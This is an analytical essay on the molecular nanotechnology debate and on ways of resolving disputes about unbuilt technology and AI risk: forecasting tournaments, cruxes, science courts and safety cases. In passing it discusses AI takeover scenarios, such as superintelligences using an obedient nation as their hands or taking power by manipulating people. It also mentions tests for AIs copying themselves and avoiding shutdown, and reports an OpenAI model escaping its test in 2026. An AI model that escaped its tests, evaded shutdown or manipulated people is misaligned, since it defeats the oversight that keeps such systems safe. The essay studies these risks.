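A more general chemical objection applies to any nanomachine that operates outdoors. Jones worried about stray water and oxygen even in a sealed nanofactory, but a factory can at least have thick walls and large pumps, and it can be supplied with pure ingredients. A replicator the size of a bacterium would have to carry its own pumps and make its ingredients from whatever was around it. Cells make theirs with enzymes, which grip and release molecules by changing shape, and most enzymes work best in water. If the replicator needs enzymes too, it needs a wet compartment, and it begins to resemble an ordinary cell with diamond machinery added.

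A biologist made a related point in the comments on leplen's *For FAI* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Life uses only a few dozen standard building blocks, makes mistakes at every stage and spends a lot of energy on repairs, and the biologist expected artificial systems to face similar limits. Someone answered that jets fly much faster than birds. Someone pointed out in a further reply that jets rely on concentrated fuel and an industry to build them, and that a replicator in a forest has neither.

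These objections make grey goo look unlikely, but they are weaker against a factory, which can have electricity, a vacuum and clean supplies. A rigid molecule can also control a reaction, as a floppy enzyme does. The Ottawa molecule has a rigid cage and usually puts its carbon in the right place, though only in a vacuum near absolute zero. The chemical objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's machines than against Drexler's nanofactory, because the machines have to operate in the open air.

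### Kokotajlo's million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied under titotal's post that the review had missed the main *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would move someone's view on the larger dispute. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce the technology in our lifetimes. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. The two of them gave rough probabilities:

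| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose nanofactory of diamond-like material is possible in principle | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Something self-copying and more impressive than life is possible in some material | 95% | Above 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build something of this kind within a few years | About 50% | Probably not |

The numbers make Kokotajlo and titotal look closer on the second claim than they are. Kokotajlo meant something *dramatically* more impressive than life, and programmable as well, while titotal meant anything better than bacteria and viruses and had no idea how much better it could be. Still, unlike Smalley, neither was saying "never", and they were arguing mostly about timing.

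titotal thought the AIs would face a dilemma. If they used human laboratories, they would have to work at a human pace, and if they wanted an automated laboratory, people would first have to spend years building it. Kokotajlo answered that people could simply act as the AIs' hands, and that with an obedient nation to help, a specialised laboratory might take a year or two. titotal doubted that the AIs would cooperate with one another, or that nobody in the obedient nation would warn the rest of the world. By this stage they had moved a long way from chemistry. Kokotajlo cheerfully admitted that he had made up his 50%, and said titotal's numbers looked no different.

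A few weeks later, Yudkowsky broadly endorsed what was apparently Kokotajlo's first comment. He wrote that he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. Covalent bonds are the strong bonds that hold diamond together, but they also link the backbone of every protein, so the new term covers far more designs.

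A broader claim is more likely to be true, but it gives less reason to expect anything spectacular. The commenter Muireall pointed out that diamond was attractive because machines made of it might be stiff enough to work with atomic precision every time. Softer machines depend more on chance, and need repair and recycling as cells do. Jones had made a similar complaint about supporters who tried another material whenever one failed.

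### Can thinking replace experiments?

People who agree about the physics disagree about how much experimentation a superintelligence would need. If it could work out nearly everything from existing data and simulations, it might build the machines before anyone noticed, whereas if it needed decades of trial and error, people would have much longer to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments impose some limit. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop doesn't change. In general, if experiments take up a share s of a project and the AI thinks k times as fast as people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

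1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that titotal's 60 years were split evenly between thinking and laboratory work. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, would finish the thinking in about a day but still need 30 years in the laboratory. To finish in three years, it would also have to do the laboratory work ten times as fast. The 60-year figure is for a field with very few researchers, so running many laboratories at once might provide much of that speedup.

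Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence can also reduce the need for experiments. A clever researcher can find the answer in old data, choose a faster test, run many tests at once, or build something that works whichever theory is right. They point to Einstein, whose theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse. They also cite space probes, which engineers have to get right without repeated launches, and the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early.

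The examples support a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from them. Einstein was looking for a simple law. Chemists already have the relevant law, quantum mechanics, but they can't solve its equations exactly for more than a few particles, and the approximations can disagree, as they did about the germanium tool. Engineers test the parts of a space probe thoroughly on the ground. The genome project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, with most of the mapping done in the last two, after better equipment became available. This suggests that progress can become very fast, but only after someone has built the right tools.

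Commenters on leplen's post had discussed this ten years earlier. One, who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology, thought that Drexler had the physics right but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build it went well beyond Drexler's. Someone asked how natural selection had managed without any intelligence. The reply was that it used trial and error, which an AI would do faster and with fewer errors. But evolution's trials took place in the physical world, over billions of years and in an immense number of organisms, so its success is weak evidence of how far an AI could get by thinking.

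Protein design now gives some direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets, and that specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (about one in nine) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target.

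The models did better when they changed something that already worked. In a second round, they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound.

Both sides can use these results. Very few of the possible protein chains would bind to a given target, so one success in nine designs means that reasoning has replaced an enormous amount of blind searching. But the other eight designs showed no binding, and people had to test them in a laboratory to find out which ones failed.

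How much laboratory work remains depends on whether researchers can test the parts separately. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts, and each attempt at a part has a one-in-nine chance of working. If researchers can test each part by itself, they need about 90 tests on average. If they can test only the whole machine, and the parts succeed or fail independently, each complete design has one chance in 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, of working. Jones's worries about heat, friction and contamination suggest that some faults in a nanofactory would show up only when the parts ran together.

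Proteins are also an unusually easy case. Researchers can learn from a huge stock of known structures, and living cells will manufacture a new design. Mechanosynthesis has no equivalent of either. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that even for proteins, tests done only on a computer are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says AI's gains came more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology requires laboratory work.

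The evidence so far suggests that AI greatly reduces the number of experiments needed but can't replace them entirely. No one yet knows whether that leaves three years of work on a nanofactory or thirty. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AIs to develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting to invent new technologies on their own.

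Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what equipment they have, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people could then debate what extra ability AIs would need. Such an estimate would have helped Kokotajlo and titotal, who had to guess.

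In Soft Machines, Jones says that if politics had held molecular nanotechnology back, he thinks an advanced AI might plausibly develop it quickly. If Drexler instead drew the wrong lesson from biology, it isn't clear that AI will help. But a superintelligence might avoid Drexler's mistake, conclude that soft machines work better, and build those. Jones's argument is therefore better evidence against diamond machines than against danger from AI.

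### Is it a good example to use?

leplen, who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, was worried about AI and wanted other scientists to worry too. ("FAI" in the post's title stands for "friendly AI".) But passages about AIs that quickly invent molecular nanotechnology set off "every crackpot alarm I have". leplen thought they made AI researchers look less serious, and for no good reason, since an AI could take power by manipulating people and out-planning its opponents.

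Yudkowsky replied with a link to *Nanosystems* and said people had already had this discussion. leplen answered that the matter might be settled for Yudkowsky but wasn't for his audience. Yudkowsky objected that leplen had first said the physics was unsupported and then, when shown the support, had switched to complaining about bad publicity. The objection was fair in part, because leplen's post does mix the two complaints. But leplen was right that citing *Nanosystems* doesn't settle the matter, because the book is about what the machines could do, and leplen also doubted that anyone could get from some bottles of chemicals to an assembler just by being clever enough.

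If nanotechnology were the only way an AI could defeat humanity, any doubt about nanotechnology would apply equally to the conclusion that an AI could win, but the doubt matters much less if nanotechnology is one way among many. Kokotajlo, for example, put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at 50% and the chance of a diamond-like one at 5%. If he learned just that the diamond-like one was impossible, his 50% should fall only to about 47%.

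Confidence should fall further if diamond failed for a reason that also applied to other materials, such as a need for endless experiments. People also tend to choose the example they find most convincing, so when it fails, they should be somewhat less sure of the ones they didn't mention.

Sometimes an example only makes an argument less credible. titotal notes that the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement around AI risk, cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the whole subject and called the idea "patently ridiculous". That inference is bad because an AI could be dangerous without such bacteria. But a reader who can't judge the claims about AI can reasonably look at how the same author handles chemistry. A materials scientist who finds overconfidence there has some reason to expect it elsewhere.

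Replacing nanotechnology with established technology, such as hacking or engineered diseases, avoids these problems. Readers can look up what these have already done, and governments employ people to prevent them. Yudkowsky and Soares did roughly this in their takeover story.

Arguing only from familiar threats has drawbacks too. Someone in 1850 who considered only existing weapons would have badly underestimated those of the next hundred years, and a superintelligence might invent things faster than people did. Familiar examples also lead people to propose familiar defenses, such as better passwords and vaccines, which may be no use against an unfamiliar threat. One of leplen's commenters warned that if nanotechnology is a real danger, leaving it out to win support could produce a movement that backs the wrong precautions.

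People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe also use nanotechnology to answer sceptics who say that an AI would keep us alive because it depended on us. Hacking wouldn't end that dependence, but a machine that builds more machines from air and sunlight would end it almost at once. Without such a machine, the AI needs robots, mines and factories, which take longer to build and are hard to hide. Anyone who says that an AI could do without people within months of its creation is assuming nanotechnology, or something equally fast, and has to defend that assumption.

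## Which ways of arguing about unbuilt technology have been tested?

Kokotajlo and titotal put numbers on their disagreement, but they had no method for bringing the numbers closer together. Drexler had proposed one in 1986, in a chapter of *Engines of Creation* about how to establish technical facts when experts quarrel in public. He called it a *fact forum* and adapted it from the *science court*, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967, according to *Science Court* (Jurs 2010). People have since tried several other ways to make such disputes more productive, and some have produced results that we can compare.

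### Fact forums and science courts

A fact forum deals only with questions of fact and leaves policy to others. Drexler's version went roughly like this:

1. Each side lists its main factual claims, with the most important first.
2. The sides argue about the claims at the top of the lists and cross-examine each other, while a referee looks for statements that both can accept.
3. Where they still disagree, a technical panel writes an opinion on what is known and what remains uncertain.
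4. The organisers publish the arguments, the agreed statements and the panel's opinions.

Kantrowitz led a presidential task force that worked out a similar plan in the 1970s. According to *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, the judges would be scientists from neighboring fields who had taken no part in the dispute. Their report would have no legal force but would inform whoever had to make the decision.

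This would have helped Drexler and Smalley. Under cross-examination, Drexler could have corrected Smalley's misreading about enzymes in a minute. Smalley would also have had to put his best claim, about how few reactions are reliable, near the top of his list instead of in the last letter.

The one serious attempt to convene a science court failed. In 1977 Rudy Perpich, the governor of Minnesota, tried to hold one on the health and safety effects of a 172-mile, 400,000-volt power line that two electricity co-operatives were building across the west of the state.

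Critics had warned that facts and values are hard to separate. For example, if people fear a power line, nearby houses may lose value even if the line is harmless, so a finding that it is harmless doesn't settle whether the owners have a complaint. Kantrowitz replied, in essence, that people could separate facts and values better than they do. He argued for this in *The Separation of Facts and Values* because he thought scientists and officials could otherwise present their own political aims as expertise. His reply works fairly well for molecular manufacturing. Whether a tool will leave a carbon atom on a surface doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a referee could have ruled Smalley's appeal to frightened schoolchildren out of order.

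The burden of proof can also be unequal. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines a science court on whether apple juice is harmful to people who drink five gallons a year. Someone who thinks it is can win by demonstrating one harmful effect. The other side has to show that there are none, which Mazur points out is intrinsically difficult, as is showing that an event is impossible. Smalley took on this kind of burden when he wrote "never". A fair panel would have had to conclude that he hadn't met it, but also that this didn't show Drexler's machine would work.

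One side in a dispute can benefit more from delay than from a verdict. Opponents of a power line gain from every month that a hearing holds up construction, while a company that can keep building during the hearing has no reason to hurry it. Even a completed hearing may not satisfy its participants. The geographer Robert Kates took part in a later science court, on global warming. In *Science Court*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*, he describes how the court's adversarial nature discouraged him.

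*Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* returned to the idea in 1989, the year two chemists announced that they had achieved cold fusion, or nuclear fusion at room temperature. But other laboratories could try that experiment, and within months their failures to reproduce the result had persuaded most physicists that the claim was wrong. A science court is more useful when nobody can do the experiment, although its panel then has less evidence to consider.

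No fact forum on molecular manufacturing seems to have been held, and the published record doesn't show that anyone decided against one. The most likely reason is that a forum needs two willing sides, and Smalley never took up Drexler's requests for an independent review. He already had the Nobel Prize and the support of the people who ran the funding programme, so he could only lose by agreeing. The letters between Phoenix and Moriarty, who both took part willingly, came closest to a fact forum.

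### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to testing whether structured argument works. One of its leading researchers is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for identifying *superforecasters*, people who have been unusually good at predicting events over the next year or two.

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The organisers rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports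 that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's estimates.

Some readers thought the participants had not engaged with each other enough. The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change one of their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the study the following year.

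Eleven sceptics and 11 concerned participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

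The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
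| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has at least one of several terrible effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change in estimates at the end had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI more seriously after GPT-4 was released that spring.

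The disagreement didn't come mainly from misunderstanding either. When the organisers asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched that side's own. Both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real examples as reasons for doubt, and the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment as reasons for worry. Drexler and Smalley never reached this level of mutual understanding, but it evidently does little to make people accept an opponent's argument.

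The lower rows of the table show where the groups differed. They agreed that very capable AI would probably come this century and that it could eventually go very badly, but the sceptics expected everything after its arrival to take centuries longer. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this partly to different starting points. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. People disagreed about *Nanosystems* in much the same way.

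### What makes a good crux?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

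That seems very little for eight weeks' work, but arithmetic limits how much anyone can expect a question to change their estimate. Their present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will move to 1% or higher.

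The same rule tells us which questions can bring people together. Take two people who put the danger at 25% and 1%, a gap of 24 points, and suppose they agree to wait for a test like METR's:

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance they give to a positive result | 60% | 10% |
| Their estimate of the danger after a positive result | 30% | 4% |
| Their estimate after a negative result | 17.5% | about 0.7% |

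A positive result would widen the gap to 26 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 17. These numbers are invented, but each person's are consistent. Both also expect the gap to shrink on average. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average, but the worried person expects the sceptic's to rise to about 2.7%, and the sceptic expects the worried person's to fall to about 19%.

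Now suppose they had agreed about how likely a positive result was. Whatever that probability, the average gap afterwards would still be 24 points, as long as the worried person stayed the more worried of the two. So a question can be very informative to both people and still not be expected to reduce their disagreement. For that, they usually have to *predict* different answers. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, which helps explain why questions due by 2030 did so little to reduce their disagreement.

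The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics were most interested in lethal new technologies and in demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, while the concerned participants were most interested in whether alignment research was succeeding. An OpenAI model's escape from its test in 2026 is the sort of real event the sceptics had asked for, but it falls well short of the full list of abilities in the METR question. Near-term economic effects, which people argue about constantly, were a weak crux for both groups.

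One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views could be sensible, since a trusted colleague may have noticed something important, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can keep the same view for a long time.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for the tournament's result, which is that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because nobody could embarrass them with the answer. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. That pattern fits this explanation, but it would also appear if they simply expected the danger to come late. Either way, people debating machines decades in the future get very little of the feedback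 that normally corrects them.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and the results on three standard tests of AI systems, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

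Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

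The people who did best on these questions didn't agree about extinction, so they have no shared view that we could give more weight. The correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero.

Later forecasts were also too cautious about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular panel of AI experts that the institute now runs. In 2025 its median member gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. When more than a thousand AI researchers were surveyed at the end of 2024, their median estimate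 for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, includes his own mistakes. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most people expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. He thinks the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

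The sceptics' forecasts did better on molecular manufacturing, but the enthusiasts have been closer so far on AI, at least about what the systems can do. The AI results should make the 2023 sceptics doubt their date of 2450, which depended on slow progress. They are much weaker evidence about whether capable systems will turn against people or whether anyone could stop them.

The most recent estimates of the danger still differ widely. In May and June 2026 the expert panel gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute put a similar question to four leading AI models in September, and their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test that July.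 But such tests measure accuracy on questions that are soon resolved, and that accuracy didn't identify which humans were the best judges of extinction risk either. The models also learned from what people have written about AI, so their agreement with any group of people is not independent evidence.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to single probabilities for such questions. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you can't see, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Reporting a single number in between hides the fact that looking at the three unseen sides would remove most of the uncertainty.

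A range of probabilities is a good way to think about a nanofactory. Someone who gives it a single figure of 40% may have studied the evidence and found it evenly balanced, or may have no idea, and a funder needs to know which. The funder still has to choose, but a wide range is a reason to pay for a closer look first.

### Who has to prove what?

Argument has seldom changed people's views much on these questions, and forecasts of distant disasters can't be scored in time to be useful. Another approach is to decide in advance who has to produce the evidence.

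A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to write it and cannot go ahead unless the argument is good enough. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

AI developers have started to adopt the idea. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous levels of ability. Similarly, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a new model's most serious risks acceptable.

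Critics of AI companies have usually had to show that a system is dangerous. A safety case instead requires the company to show that it isn't, so the company can no longer defend the system by saying that nobody has proved it will do harm. This matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side with the burden of proof then loses by default.

A safety case has a weakness, because the people writing it want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fault. How good a safety case is depends on how well an outsider looks for faults in it, so it still needs something like cross-examination.

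People in the nanotechnology debate argued about the burden of proof without saying what decision the proof was for. Chris Phoenix complained on Nanotechnology Now in 2004 that scientists don't want anyone to discuss things nobody has demonstrated, and that engineers won't support a design until someone has proved it. He thought Drexler was doing something in between and got no credit from either group. But a proposal can deserve a small grant without deserving a large one, and people can reasonably refuse to build a machine they would happily study. A 5% chance that a nanofactory would work may justify spending a few million dollars on experiments, but nobody should switch on a finished machine that has a 5% chance of escaping and multiplying.

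Safety cases for AI often argue either that the system cannot do the harm or that safeguards would prevent it. Smalley in effect made the first argument for all of nanotechnology when he told the public not to worry because assemblers were impossible. A regulator reviewing this as a safety case would have asked him to rule out every kind of assembler, which his argument about fingers could not do. Phoenix and Drexler made the second argument in 2004, when they said that machines dependent on prepared chemicals could not replicate out of control. A regulator would have asked to see the design and asked which chemicals it needed, whether any of them occurred outdoors, and what would stop someone from modifying it.

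None of this could have happened in 2003, because there was no machine to license. But a rule could have set when the duty would begin, for example before anyone built a device that could make a working copy of itself. People could have agreed to such a rule even if they disagreed about whether anyone would ever build one.

### Mechanosynthesis as a list of claims

Opponents seem to do better when they can run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done this. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One of the last group explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition was right. These are self-reports, but they describe more change in beliefs than the AI study produced.

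Drexler and Smalley's dispute over reliable mechanosynthesis can be turned into questions of this kind. None of the people in the table agreed to these tests, which are inferred from what each said.

| Claim | Observation | Who should change their mind | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool can place atoms without other tools to hold the neighbours | It works at a chosen site in 90 of 100 attempts | Smalley, as of 2001 | Done, near absolute zero |
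| A modest set of reactions can build products, reload tools and make new tools | Supporters name the set in advance, and a laboratory gets all of it to work | Smalley, as of 2003 | A few reactions shown, no complete set |
| Calculation can identify reactions that will work | Supporters name ten, and nine usually go wrong | Drexler | No such test reported |
| A tool can work repeatedly | One tool reloads and places carbon 100 times, with at most one failure | Moriarty, who doubts that the method will scale up | Each molecule works once |
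| Finished parts keep their shape | A small gear rearranges itself after calculations said it was stable | Freitas and Merkle | Nobody has built one |
| The method is useful outside a cold vacuum | The same reactions work reliably at room temperature | Jones, who otherwise saw almost no economic value in it | Experiments at about 4 kelvin |

Most of the famous exchange was about the first claim, but it would be a poor crux now because Moriarty and other informed critics already accept it. The fourth claim is a much better crux because every nanofactory design needs tools that work repeatedly. Supporters therefore have to predict success, while a sceptic can reasonably predict that reloading will damage the tool.

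A failure would be harder to interpret, because supporters could say, as they often did, that another tool might work. They should therefore say beforehand how many tool designs they would try. If they think each has an independent 50% chance of success, five failures in a row should happen only about 3% of the time, and they would then have to admit that 50% was probably too high.

Researchers also need to set the number of trials in advance. Under the rule in the table, a tool that works 99.9% of the time would pass about 99.5% of the time, while one that works 93% of the time, the overall success rate in the Ottawa group's carbon experiments, would pass only about 0.6% of the time. A hundred trials are therefore enough to tell the two apart, and that number is feasible, since the Ottawa group made 351 attempts for a single paper. To show directly that a tool fails less than once in a million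 attempts, researchers would need about three million trials without a failure, which would require much faster machines.
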